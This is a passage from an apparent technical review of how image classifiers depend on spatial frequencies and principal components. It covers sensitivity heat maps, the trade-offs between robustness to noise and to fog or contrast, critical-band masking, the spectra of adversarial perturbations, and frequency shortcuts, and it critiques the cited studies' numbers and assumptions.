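For a fixed total $\sum|\hat\delta|^2$, the output is largest when all of the disturbance is in the wave with the highest gain. Tsuzuku and Sato prove a version of this for stacks of linear convolutional layers whose edges wrap around. The proof is only a guide for real networks, which are not linear. They also tested multi-layer perceptrons, which do not share weights across positions, and in most cases found no comparable sensitive spots.

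Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, argue instead that the sensitivity of CNNs comes from the data, because natural images concentrate their power at low and middle frequencies. The two accounts are compatible, since the architecture could make waves the relevant directions while the data determine which waves matter most. Krishnamachari (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the sensitive frequencies depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. His method also takes much less computation than a full map, because the Fourier transform of the gradient with respect to the pixels gives the slope along every wave at once. However, a slope describes only very small disturbances.

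The published ImageNet maps use "high frequency" for different ranges, so their results for fine noise seem to conflict. Tsuzuku and Sato found networks most sensitive to middle frequencies and relatively robust to high ones, while Yin and colleagues found an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 highly sensitive to everything except the lowest frequencies. Yin and colleagues' map covers only the central 63 by 63 frequencies, up to 31 cycles in each direction out of a possible 112, so most of what they call high would count as middle on Tsuzuku and Sato's map.

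### What robustness to fine noise costs

Yin and colleagues used the maps to compare training methods. Noise augmentation adds random pixel noise to the training pictures, while adversarial training uses pictures with small changes computed to make the network err. On CIFAR-10, both methods made a Wide ResNet far less sensitive to high-frequency waves and somewhat more sensitive to the lowest-frequency ones. When Yin and colleagues added noise only in a narrow band around zero frequency, the ordinarily trained network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the others.

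They then tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, a standard set of corrupted test pictures. The table gives some of the accuracies in per cent, averaged over five levels of severity. AutoAugment is a learned mixture of image transformations. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because CIFAR-10-C includes them.

| Test pictures | Ordinary | Noise-augmented | Adversarially trained | AutoAugment |
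|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |

Noise augmentation and adversarial training improved accuracy under noise and many blurs, which mostly disturb fine components, but reduced it under fog and contrast changes, which have most of their energy at low frequencies. Yin and colleagues conclude that both methods make a network rely more on coarse, low-frequency components, so it loses more accuracy when those change. Results on ImageNet were similar, with noise augmentation raising accuracy under Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 69.6% and lowering it under fog from 57.2% to 47.4%.

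The evidence for a trade-off is stronger for noise augmentation than for adversarial training, which also lowered accuracy on uncorrupted pictures by 9 points. Contrast changes lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 10 points from its uncorrupted level and the ordinary network's by 14, so the adversarially trained network's lower score under contrast changes reflects its lower accuracy overall. Fog does show a trade-off, since the adversarially trained network lost 15 points and the ordinary network lost 6.

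Filters built into the network support the explanation more directly, because they change only frequency. With a low-pass filter at the front, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy rose to 87.7% on glass blur but fell to 81.9% on fog and 69.2% on contrast. On ImageNet, a mild high-pass filter raised accuracy from 57.2% to 64.6% on fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% on contrast, but lowered it by about one point on uncorrupted pictures.

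One experiment went against the frequency account. Yin and colleagues made "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency, and trained a network on pictures containing it. The network's heat map showed better resistance to low-frequency waves, yet its accuracy on the most severe real fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that low frequencies are harder to ignore because they carry so much of the content of natural pictures. Fog is also a structured change, and noise that matches its strength at each frequency does not reproduce that structure. A heat map shows the effect of one wave at a time, so it can miss the effect of many waves in a particular arrangement.

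The network trained with AutoAugment did better than the ordinary network on every corruption except pixelation, so a network can get better at handling noise without getting worse on fog or contrast changes. There was still some trade-off between frequencies, because Yin and colleagues found some at which it was less robust than the ordinary network. Other researchers used the maps to examine their own training methods. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) reports that AugMix, another mixture of transformations, improved robustness in some middle- and high-frequency regions. *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition* (2022) used low-pass test pictures instead and found that networks modelled on biological vision rely on a mix of low and middle frequencies. The paper attributes their good results on fog and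 contrast changes to that mix.

### Sensitivity without use

It is tempting to read a heat map as a map of what the classifier uses, but a simple linear classifier shows why this can be wrong. Suppose its score is

$$s=\sum_k w_k a_k$$

where $a_k$ is the strength of wave $k$ in the picture and $w_k$ is the weight the classifier gives it. Noise of size $v$ on wave $k$ moves the score by $w_k v$. The natural variation of that wave from picture to picture, with standard deviation $\sigma_k$, moves the score by about $w_k\sigma_k$. The heat map therefore ranks waves by $|w_k|$, while their contribution to ordinary classifications depends on $|w_k|\sigma_k$. If the classifier gives a one-cycle wave and a 16-cycle wave the same weight, they look equally important on the map, although the coarse wave, being typically about 28 times as strong, moves the score 28 times as much in practice.

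A classifier can even be sensitive to a wave that it never uses. Gradient descent changes the weights of a linear classifier only along directions in which the training pictures differ from zero. If no training picture contains some fine wave, the weight on that wave keeps its random initial value, and a test picture with enough of the wave will get the wrong label.

Fine noise can also interfere with coarse signals inside the network. Many CNNs shrink the picture as they process it by keeping, for example, every second position. A wave with 15 cycles across 32 pixels then becomes indistinguishable from a wave with one cycle across the remaining 16. This effect, called aliasing, appears in Tsuzuku and Sato's analysis as a mixing of frequencies in layers that skip positions. A network might therefore fail under fine noise because the noise has corrupted its coarse signals.

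Low sensitivity to noise doesn't prove that a classifier ignores a component either, since it may depend heavily on a coarse wave that is too strong for the noise to alter much. For example, errors are rare in the blue centre of the ordinary network's map, even though most classifiers can hardly do without the components there.

### Critical-band masking

Random noise one octave wide avoids much of this distortion. An octave is a doubling of frequency, for example from 28 to 56 cycles per image. The number of waves in an octave grows as the square of the frequency, which nearly cancels the drop in power per wave. If amplitude falls as $1/f^{1.2}$, an octave centred on 112 cycles holds about a fifth as much image power as one centred on 1.75 cycles, whereas single waves at those frequencies would differ in power by a factor of more than 20,000. Octave-wide noise of constant power therefore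 gives coarse and fine bands much more similar signal-to-noise ratios.

*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) borrows this design from research on human perception. Harvey Fletcher introduced critical-band masking in 1940 to find which bands of sound frequencies listeners use, and Joshua Solomon and Denis Pelli later adapted it to find the spatial frequencies people use to read letters. If noise in one band prevents recognition and equally strong noise in other bands does not, the experimenter infers that recognition depends on that band, which vision researchers call a channel.

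Subramanian and colleagues converted ImageNet photographs to greyscale and reduced their contrast to 20%, so that strong noise would not push pixels past black or white. They added noise at four strengths in seven octave-wide bands, and kept some pictures free of noise. Fourteen people and 76 pretrained networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. The people had unlimited time. For each band, the researchers found the noise strength at which accuracy dropped to 50%, converted it to a sensitivity on a scale of 0 to 4, and fitted a bell curve across the bands:

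$$f(x)=A\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where $x$ counts octaves. The curve's centre is the most important frequency, and its width at half its height, $2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4}$, is the bandwidth of the channel.

People had a bandwidth of 1.00 octave, typically centred between 28 and 56 cycles per image, in line with earlier results for letters and striped patterns. The networks' bandwidths ranged from 2.30 octaves for a vision transformer to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Noise at lower and higher frequencies that did not affect people therefore made the networks less accurate.

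The measured human channel is as narrow as the noise bands, so the experiment could not have resolved a much narrower one. The networks' channels may look broad partly because the networks classify dim grey images poorly in general. When Subramanian and colleagues left out the usual rescaling of pixel values, only 20 of the 76 networks exceeded 50% accuracy even without noise. If a network starts just above 50%, weak noise in almost any band will push its accuracy below that threshold, and its fitted channel will look broad whichever frequencies it uses.

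Bandwidth alone explained 29% of the variation among networks in shape bias, the share of pictures with conflicting shape and texture that a network classifies by shape. Adding centre frequency and peak sensitivity raised this to 51%. Networks with narrower channels were more shape-biased, and people, who have the narrowest channel, classify nearly all such pictures by shape. The shape-bias scores come from the conflict test, so Burgert and colleagues' objections to that test apply here too.

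The link with adversarial robustness is harder to interpret. Among adversarially trained networks, the same three properties explained 66% of the variation in accuracy on attacked pictures, but the more robust networks had wider channels, further from the human width. Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless suggest that narrowing the channel might make networks more robust. The 66% is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because they describe a series of only ten ResNet-50s, trained against attacks of different strengths. Fitting three predictors to ten unrelated points would explain a third of the variation on average.

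Subramanian and colleagues note that masking and filtering give different results in people. The two tests could also give different results in networks, for the reasons that apply to heat maps, though octave-wide noise removes the largest imbalance.

### Sharing credit among bands

Adding noise does not solve the problem of overlap, in which a classifier seems not to need a band because it can use another instead. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2024), in *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*, address this problem with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Here, the members are frequency bands. The method deletes bands instead of adding noise. It tries every combination of bands and averages the results.

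For a set of bands $S$, let $x_S$ be the picture with only those bands kept. The worth of the set is the average gain in the logarithm of the probability $Q$ that the classifier gives the correct label $y$, compared with a blank picture:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log Q(y\mid x_S)-\log Q(y\mid x_\emptyset)\right]$$

With $M$ bands in the full set $I$, the credit of band $i$ is

$$\psi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq I\setminus\{i\}}\frac{1}{M}\binom{M-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

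The term in square brackets is what band $i$ adds to a set that lacks it, and the weights give each set size the same total influence.

Suppose the coarse half of the spectrum has a value of 2.0 on its own, the fine half 1.2, and both together 2.2. Deleting the fine half lowers the total by only 0.2, although its value alone is 1.2. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.7. The coarse half has a value of 2.0 alone and adds 1.0 to the fine half, so its Shapley value is 1.5, and the two Shapley values sum to 2.2. The score thus combines the low-pass and high-pass tests into one figure per band and splits the credit for overlapping information between the bands.

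Luo and colleagues used 200 pictures and eight bands, which can be combined in 256 ways. Credit was uneven across bands in pretrained ImageNet networks but nearly uniform in networks with random weights. Coarse bands received more credit in vision transformers than in most CNNs, although EfficientNet, a CNN, was comparable to the transformers. Networks in which coarse bands received more credit also tended to withstand noise, blur and adversarial perturbations better.

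That correlation is partly a result of tuning. To get a single robustness score per network, Luo and colleagues multiplied the credit of successive bands by 1, 0.75, 0.75² and so on, and they chose 0.75 because it gave the best correlation with robustness. The method also has the main weakness of deletion, since 255 of its 256 versions of each picture lack at least one band and are unfamiliar to the network. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) also presents this method.

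In an experiment relevant to overfitting, Luo and colleagues trained three networks on Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, after replacing between 20% and 100% of the labels with random ones. The more labels they replaced, the more evenly the credit was spread across the bands, which they interpreted as a shift towards fine components. But untrained networks show the same even spread. A network trained on random labels has learned little that helps it classify new images, so an even spread may mean only that no band helps it much.

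### Where adversarial perturbations lie

An adversarial attack searches for the small change to an image that does the most damage, so the change's spectrum shows which frequencies fool the network most easily. Yin and colleagues used a standard attack called projected gradient descent, which follows the network's gradient in repeated small steps and keeps the total change under a limit. The perturbations for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network were spread across all frequencies, which makes them much finer-grained than natural images. They were concentrated at low frequencies when the network had been adversarially trained.

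Filtering out fine components is therefore a poor defence, because the ordinary network is also vulnerable at middle and fairly low frequencies, and an attacker can perturb those instead. Tsuzuku and Sato likewise found that the perturbations of a simpler attack clustered at the frequencies that were sensitive in their maps, and that these frequencies differed among datasets and architectures.

Early results in principal-component coordinates seemed more clear-cut. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016, *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*) computed the strength of every principal component in a picture and divided each by its usual standard deviation across the dataset, which is a form of whitening. Adversarial pictures had unusually large values in the lowest-ranked components. On CIFAR-10, they measured the variance of the values from the 2,500th component onwards. An adversarial picture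 made in small steps had a higher variance than a clean one about 93% of the time, and one made in a single large step always did. When they required the attack to keep this variance normal, it failed on 92% of CIFAR-10 pictures and on every handwritten digit from MNIST.

Whitening causes much of this effect. It divides each weak component by a very small standard deviation, which magnifies any change in that component, so random noise would also raise the variance. The finding shows that the perturbations don't follow the falling spectrum of natural images, but it doesn't show that networks use the weakest components to classify images.

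Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, traced the MNIST result to the blank borders around the digits. Border pixels are almost always black, so the components that describe them have almost no variance, and whitening greatly magnifies even a slight change in them. This would explain why Hendrycks and Gimpel found some MNIST values more than 10 billion standard deviations from normal. Carlini and Wagner designed attacks that defeated all ten of the published detectors they tested. On CIFAR-10, they could evade every detector without making changes that a person could see. They concluded that the supposed signs of adversarial images had come from particular attacks and datasets.

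### Does relying on coarse components make a network robust?

Several groups have found that robust networks depend more on coarse components. Zhe Li and colleagues (2023) reported this in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information in natural images*, and Subramanian and colleagues describe their results as broadly in agreement. But relying on coarse components does not necessarily make a network robust. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) compared an adversarially trained network with one that had learned to use low frequencies without adversarial training. Both relied on coarse components, but the second had no resistance to a 20-step attack.

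Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested the causal question directly. They began with networks trained to classify ImageNet pictures while matching brain-scan responses from successive areas of the human visual system. Networks matched to later areas resist attacks better. They attacked these networks and several controls, then measured the share of the perturbations' power in each octave. Robustness rose with the share between 28 and 56 cycles, the human channel, with a rank correlation of 0.98. It also rose with the share below 3.5 cycles (0.87), but fell with the shares between 7 and 14 cycles (−0.67) and between 56 and 112 cycles (−0.81), so the relation did not run steadily in one direction from coarse to fine.

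Next they tried to produce the same robustness by shifting frequency reliance alone. In 30% or 50% of the training pictures, they kept one band intact and scrambled the phases of all other waves. Scrambling moves each wave's crests without changing its strength, so the scrambled bands keep their power but no longer show the object. The attacks confirmed that the training had shifted the networks' reliance towards the intended bands.

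Networks pushed towards the human channel became less robust, and a stronger push reduced robustness further. Pushing networks towards low frequencies improved robustness modestly at best, although it shifted their frequency profiles much more than brain matching had. Pushing them towards both bands together also reduced robustness. When Shao and colleagues scrambled only the human channel, robustness fell, but by less than when they scrambled the frequencies below 3.5 cycles.

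These results count against Subramanian and colleagues' suggestion that a narrower, more human channel would protect networks. However, the experiment only moved the networks towards the human band and did not show that their channels had narrowed to one octave. Shao and colleagues think that brain matching teaches a network which features to extract, and that those features lie mostly in certain bands, so a network directed to the same bands could still learn other, more fragile features there. Consistent with this, most of the networks trained on scrambled pictures were no closer to the brain responses than ordinary ones.

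## Training new classifiers on one part of the spectrum

A classifier trained on ordinary pictures may fail on a band because the band contains no information about the label, or because the classifier never learned to use the band. The test of availability, which trains a new classifier on that band alone, helps distinguish the two cases.

The new classifier's accuracy is only a lower bound on the information in the band. A score well above chance shows that the band contains usable information, but a low score may mean that this network did not learn to use it in the training time given. This is more likely for weak components, because gradient descent learns weak signals slowly.

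Several bands can also hold the same information. A sharp edge contains waves of many frequencies that line up at the edge, so a network given only the high-frequency waves can still locate the outline. Finding a lot of useful information in one band therefore doesn't imply that other bands have little.

### Globs of colour and invisible detail

In 2019, Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on pictures filtered so severely that people could hardly use them. With a low-pass filter that left only what they call globs of colour, a network still classified more than 30% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. A network reached about 50% with a high-pass filter that left the pictures so faint that Yin and colleagues had to rescale the pixel values before printing them.

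Their robustness experiments include a milder low-pass test, in which one ImageNet network received only a 45-by-45 square of low frequencies, about 4% of the coefficients in a 224-by-224 picture. It scored 70.8% on uncorrupted pictures, against 76.2% for the ordinary network. The other 96% of the coefficients thus added about 5 points, although fine components by themselves can support an accuracy of 50%. Most of the information about the label in the fine components must therefore also be present in the coarse ones.

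The 50% probably understates what all the fine components hold, because the high-pass filter discards some of them. It keeps only a square of the spectrum centred on the wave that varies fastest both horizontally and vertically, so it removes fine stripes that run exactly horizontally or vertically. Those stripes make up much of the fine detail in walls, windows and horizons.

### Ranking components by their share of variance

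Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, argued that the low-variance principal components of an image dataset are the more informative ones. They used TinyImageNet, a collection of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, and projected the photographs onto either the highest-variance or the lowest-variance components. They then trained a ResNet9, a small convolutional network, on the projected photographs. Test accuracy was 45% with the top components holding 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the bottom components holding only 20%.

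Classifiers trained on the bottom block also did better at other shares of variance and on other photograph datasets, with and without data augmentation. The exception was images without a background, such as isolated digits. In these images the object produces nearly all the variance, so the components that vary most also describe it. In a photograph, a bright sky or a dark wall can produce much of the variance but reveal little about the object in front of it.

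Balestriero and LeCun were mainly interested in autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then rebuild it. Training an autoencoder to minimise pixel error favours the high-variance components, which would hurt classification if the labels depended on the others. In one experiment, they trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, also training one of each pair to separate the classes. At the same reconstruction error, accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. The features that helped with classification evidently had very little effect on pixel error.

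They also derived a measure of how well the two goals agree when everything is linear. Let $Y$ be a table of labels with one row per class and one column per picture, and let $v_j$ list the strength of component $j$ in every picture, scaled to length one. With $D$ components in total,

$$\text{alignment}(k)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert Y^\top Y v_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{D}\lVert Y^\top Y v_j\rVert^2}$$

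Alignment is roughly how much of the labels a linear predictor can fit from the first $k$ components, divided by how much it can fit from all of them. On images without a background, alignment was already high with 20% of the components. It rose more slowly for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, which has similar pictures but a tenth as many classes. On TinyImageNet it rose in a straight line, reaching its full value only with all the components.

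The straight line is weaker evidence than it looks because the measure uses training pictures, and any random list of numbers fits a small share of their labels by chance. Components with no linear relation to the labels would therefore each add the same small amount and also produce a straight line. The TinyImageNet result may reflect how little any linear predictor can do with photographs.

### Ranking components by number

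Ramesh and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same year. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a 16-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, using low-pass, high-pass and band-pass versions of each dataset. Every frequency band of ImageNet gave an accuracy above 60%, so the 65% described earlier for the 30–45 band was not exceptional. If amplitude falls as $1/f^{1.2}$, that band holds only about 4% of an image's variance.

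Ramesh and colleagues also trained classifiers on bands of CIFAR-10's principal components, with the same number of components in each band. Accuracy was highest for the top band and decreased for lower-ranked bands. The last band still gave 20% accuracy, twice the chance level. They conclude that the top components are the most predictive but that almost any part of the spectrum is useful.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy varied much less across the frequency bands than across the principal-component bands. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to the number of waves in each ring. Estimated by area, the ring between 30 and 45 cycles contains about 3,500 waves per colour channel, while the disc below 15 cycles contains about 700. A high-frequency ring can therefore match the accuracy of the low-frequency disc even if each of its waves carries much less information.

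Some of the accuracy in the fine bands may also come from lower frequencies that leak through the gradual Butterworth filter. With a lower cutoff at 30 cycles, the filter still passes about 13% of the amplitude of a 20-cycle wave and 3% of a 15-cycle wave. People would not notice what remains of these waves, but a network can amplify it. Leakage could account for part of the 65%, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Yin and colleagues used a sharp mask and Ramesh and colleagues' principal-component bands do not overlap.

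Ramesh and colleagues found similar results when they trained networks to estimate depth, track motion between video frames (optical flow) and label every pixel with a category. Low-pass pictures were nearly sufficient for all three tasks, and errors grew as the filters removed more of the coarse components. Networks also did well on sets of narrow bands scattered at random across the spectrum, even though each set held less than 20% of the power.

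Ramesh and colleagues also checked whether the weakest components are mostly camera noise. In M3ED, a dataset of driving and other outdoor scenes, they estimated the noise from patches of even brightness. The noise was roughly constant across the spectrum and smaller than the signal even in the weakest components. This counts against the common practice of treating low-variance components as noise, although the estimate covers one dataset and assumes the same kind of noise at every pixel.

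### Counting the components in each block

The two rankings are compatible because the studies cut the spectrum differently. Balestriero and LeCun's top and bottom blocks contain very different numbers of components, and they overlap. The blocks hold 90% and 20% of the variance, so components holding 10% of it must belong to both.

A rough count needs an estimate of how quickly the eigenvalues fall. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports that the first 16 principal components of CIFAR-10 hold about 72% of its variance. If the eigenvalues fall as a power of their rank, this figure implies

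$$\lambda_k\propto k^{-1.34}$$

Suppose that TinyImageNet, with $64\times64\times3=12{,}288$ components, follows the same law. The blocks are then as follows.

| Block | Components | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Top 90% of variance | 1 to about 231 | 231 |
| Bottom 20% of variance | about 46 to 12,288 | 12,243 |
| In both blocks | about 46 to 231 | 186 |

The bottom block has about 53 times as many components as the top one and lacks only the first 45. If those 45 were all brightness waves, they would fill a disc with a radius of about 4 cycles, and the top block would correspond to a radius of about 9 cycles. On this estimate, Balestriero and LeCun compared pictures missing detail finer than 9 cycles with pictures missing only what is coarser than 4 cycles. The second kind was, unsurprisingly, easier to classify. In their sample ImageNet pictures, the objects are also easier to recognise in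 the bottom 25% of the variance than in the top 75%.

Ramesh and colleagues make the same objection. They accept the numbers but point out that a bottom block needs nearly all the components to match the variance of a top block. The top block gives better results when both blocks have the same number of components.

Dividing the spectrum into blocks of equal variance suits questions about autoencoders, where an experimenter wants to know how useful a reconstruction is once it has captured 90% of the variance. To find where the label information is concentrated, it makes sense to use blocks with equal numbers of components. The top block's 45% accuracy is impressive in that respect, because the block contains about 2% of the components and chance is 0.5%.

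*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* partly supports both studies. It reports that some low-variance directions of CIFAR-10 are useful for classification, but are too small to help when the classifier must withstand adversarial changes. Standard networks trained on only the first 16 principal components reached at least 99% training accuracy, but those components were "not very useful for generalizing". A network can therefore memorise its training images from coarse components alone, without fine noise to help distinguish them.

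### Do five components hold 90% of CIFAR-10?

Ramesh and colleagues state that the first five principal components of CIFAR-10 hold 90% of its variance and the remaining 3,067 hold 10%. This cannot be right if 16 components hold 72%. Under the power law above, the first five hold about 57%, and it takes about 157 components to reach 90%. Other reports for CIFAR-10 put the number of components required for 90% nearer 100, so the power law overestimates it, but both figures are far above five.

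*A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (2022) reports a similar result for a second dataset, made up of objects cropped from photographs and resized to 40 by 40 pixels. The first principal component, which separates dark pictures from bright ones, accounts for about 24% of the variance, and the first five together account for about 40%.

A likely explanation is that the 90% comes from a calculation that did not subtract the average picture. Without this step, called centring, the total includes the squared size of the average picture as well as the variation around it. On a scale from 0 to 1, CIFAR-10 pixels have a mean of about 0.47 and a standard deviation of about 0.25. The average picture's share of the uncentred total is then

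$$\frac{0.47^2}{0.47^2+0.25^2}\approx 78\%$$

The average picture is nearly uniform grey, so it lies close to the first principal component, overall brightness. The first five components therefore capture this 78% plus about 57% of the remaining 22%, or about 90% in total. The match is close but not conclusive, because Ramesh and colleagues write in their methods that they did subtract the mean. Their band results hardly depend on whether they subtracted it, since they defined the bands by rank.

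Centring matters much more for Balestriero and LeCun, who cut by share of variance. The decomposition code in their paper does not subtract the average picture, although they may have subtracted it beforehand. If they did not, the first component would hold more than 80% of the total on pictures like those in CIFAR-10. The "bottom 20%" would then be almost the whole picture apart from its overall brightness, and the top 90% would be only a handful of components, which would make the gap between 45% and 55% even less surprising.

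### Information that ordinary training leaves unused

Although the fine bands are highly available, Ramesh and colleagues' ordinarily trained ImageNet network scored only 0.1% without the frequencies below 30. On CIFAR-10, accuracy likewise fell to chance when they removed the top principal components.

For depth, motion and pixel labelling, they instead tested two networks on the same pictures, filtered to one frequency band. One network had been trained on ordinary pictures and the other on that band alone, and they subtracted the second network's error from the first's. The difference was larger for bands with finer detail. This comparison accounts for how hard each band is, because the specialised network is tested on the same incomplete pictures. The ordinary network is still at a disadvantage, because it was not trained on filtered pictures.

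They attribute this to the range of the eigenvalues, which span a factor of more than a million. In a linear model, the number of gradient-descent steps needed to reach a given precision grows with the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. A network can do well on the strong components long before it has fitted the weak ones. If the weak components mostly repeat the same information, the network gains little from fitting them later.

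### Redundancy and synergy

This explanation requires the bands to be redundant, meaning they hold the same information about the label. Ramesh and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They first estimated the mutual information between the labels and each block of ten principal components. Every block carried more information about the true labels than about randomly shuffled ones, and the top blocks carried the most.

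Next they compared pairs of blocks. Let $I_1$ and $I_2$ be the information that each block gives about the label, and $I_{12}$ the information from both together. A method called partial information decomposition splits these amounts into redundant information $R$, unique information $U_1$ and $U_2$, and synergy $S$, which appears only when both blocks are available:

$$I_{12}=R+U_1+U_2+S,\qquad I_1=R+U_1,\qquad I_2=R+U_2$$

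Pure synergy occurs when a label depends on whether two coins match. Either coin alone reveals nothing, but the two together determine the label.

The three equations have four unknowns, so the method needs a separate definition of redundancy. Ramesh and colleagues assume that the two blocks and the label are jointly Gaussian, meaning that they follow a shared bell-shaped distribution. A standard definition of redundancy then reduces to

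$$R=\min(I_1,I_2)$$

They found high redundancy and high synergy across the spectrum, with little unique information outside the top components.

Much of this pattern follows from the assumption. If one block gives 0.5 units of information and the other 0.4, the formula sets $R=0.4$, $U_1=0.1$ and $U_2=0$. The weaker block can never have unique information, and two equally informative blocks count as fully redundant even if they carry entirely different information about the picture.

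The high synergy is partly built in as well. Different principal components are uncorrelated, and uncorrelated Gaussian quantities are independent. Two independent sources together give at least as much information as the sum of what they give separately, so $I_{12}\ge I_1+I_2$. It follows that

$$S=I_{12}-\max(I_1,I_2)\ge\min(I_1,I_2)=R$$

Synergy must therefore be at least as large as redundancy for every pair of blocks. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the Gaussian assumption may be poor, since labels are categories, but they are somewhat reassured by the agreement with their retraining results.

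Those retraining results are better evidence of redundancy than the decomposition is. Because every ImageNet band gave an accuracy above 60%, the average test picture was classified correctly from more than 60% of the bands. Many pictures must therefore be recognisable from several separate parts of the spectrum. In the low-pass results, accuracy gains shrink as finer components are added to the coarse ones, as expected if the fine components mostly repeat information in the coarse ones.

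### Predicting missing components from the rest

An experiment in self-supervised learning, which trains networks without labels, gives a different kind of evidence that components overlap. A masked autoencoder learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture, usually square patches covering 75% of it. In *From Pixels to Components*, Bizeul, Sutter and colleagues (2025) hid principal components instead. For each batch of pictures, they shuffled the components at random, hid enough of them to account for a chosen share of the variance, and converted the rest back into a picture. They then trained a small vision transformer to predict the hidden components.

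Bizeul and colleagues built on work by Balestriero and LeCun on which kinds of corruption help an autoencoder learn useful features. In the linear case, adding Gaussian noise to the pixels does not help, because it changes the weight of a component from $\lambda$ to $\lambda^2/(\lambda+\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is set by the strength of the noise. This expression grows with $\lambda$, so the ranking stays the same and the autoencoder keeps the same components. Hiding patches can change the ranking, but the best patch size depends on the dataset.

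Bizeul and colleagues used two tests to measure what the networks had learned. A linear probe freezes the trained network and fits a linear classifier to its output, while fine-tuning continues to train the whole network with labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the tuned rows, they chose the share to hide based on its effect on classification accuracy. In the random rows, the share varied between 10% and 90% from batch to batch.

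| What was hidden | CIFAR-10, linear probe | TinyImageNet, linear probe | CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | TinyImageNet, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, 75% | 41.7 | 11.5 | 75.7 | 37.5 |
| Patches, tuned share | 50.7 | 15.5 | 80.5 | 42.8 |
| Components, tuned share | 59.0 | 22.5 | 84.8 | 44.5 |
| Patches, random share | 41.9 | 7.5 | 77.3 | 39.7 |
| Components, random share | 44.0 | 16.9 | 80.4 | 46.9 |

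Hiding components gave better results than hiding patches in every matched comparison here. It also did better on three medical collections under the linear probe, but after fine-tuning the two methods differed little or not at all on two of them, where both were already close to 100%. Hiding components that account for about 20% of the variance was best or nearly best on all five datasets.

The task would be impossible if the components were independent, because the visible ones would carry no information about the hidden ones. Principal components are uncorrelated, but in real pictures they still depend on one another in nonlinear ways, as the waves that make up an edge do. The Gaussian assumption in Ramesh and colleagues' decomposition rules out this dependence. The classification results suggest that the components share some information about the object's class, although the first stage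 of training used no labels.

The experiment doesn't show whether the top or bottom components are more informative, because the random shuffle mixes them. It also doesn't show that principal components are special. Each one extends across the whole picture, so hiding some of them never removes an entire object, whereas hiding patches can. Fourier waves also extend across the whole picture, but Bizeul and colleagues left testing them to future work.

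## Searching for the few frequencies that decide a class

Average accuracy can hide large differences between classes. One experiment tested an 18-layer ResNet on images from ten ImageNet classes, keeping only about 5% of each image's frequencies, chosen to suit its class. The network recognised 98% of the Siamese cats and none of the wagons. Researchers call such a small set of frequencies a frequency shortcut if a classifier can use it to recognise a class without the object's wider structure.

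### Ranking frequencies one at a time

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, searched for shortcuts by removing single frequencies. (This is Shunxin Wang, not the Wang who counted the 600 CIFAR-10 pictures.) For each class $c$, they deleted one wave $(u,v)$ from the class's pictures and recorded how much the trained network's loss rose:

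$$s_c(u,v)=L_c\big(x\text{ without }(u,v)\big)-L_c(x)$$

The loss is the penalty that training minimises, and it grows as the network's probability for the correct label falls. They kept the highest-scoring 5% of frequencies, removed all others from test pictures of all ten classes, and computed two rates. The true positive rate is the share of the class's own pictures that the network labels correctly. The false positive rate is the share of other pictures that it wrongly assigns to that class. They counted a shortcut when both rates were high, since the network then seems to be responding to those frequencies whatever the picture shows.

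By this rule, the ResNet-18 had shortcuts for zebra (80% true positives, 12% false positives) and container ship (54% and 19%). Siamese cat also reached 80% true positives, but with only 4% false positives.

Testing waves one at a time can miss a shortcut because of the redundancy seen in the retraining experiments. If either of two waves is enough for the classifier to recognise an airliner, deleting just one barely raises the loss, so both get a low score.

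### Searching for groups of frequencies

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, tested groups of frequencies together. Their method, hierarchical frequency shortcut search (HFSS), looks for the set $S$ that gives the lowest loss when it is all that remains of the picture:

$$S_c=\arg\min_S L_c\big(x\text{ reduced to }S\big)$$

They could not try every set of frequencies, so they searched from large blocks of the spectrum to small ones. The steps below are for ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels.

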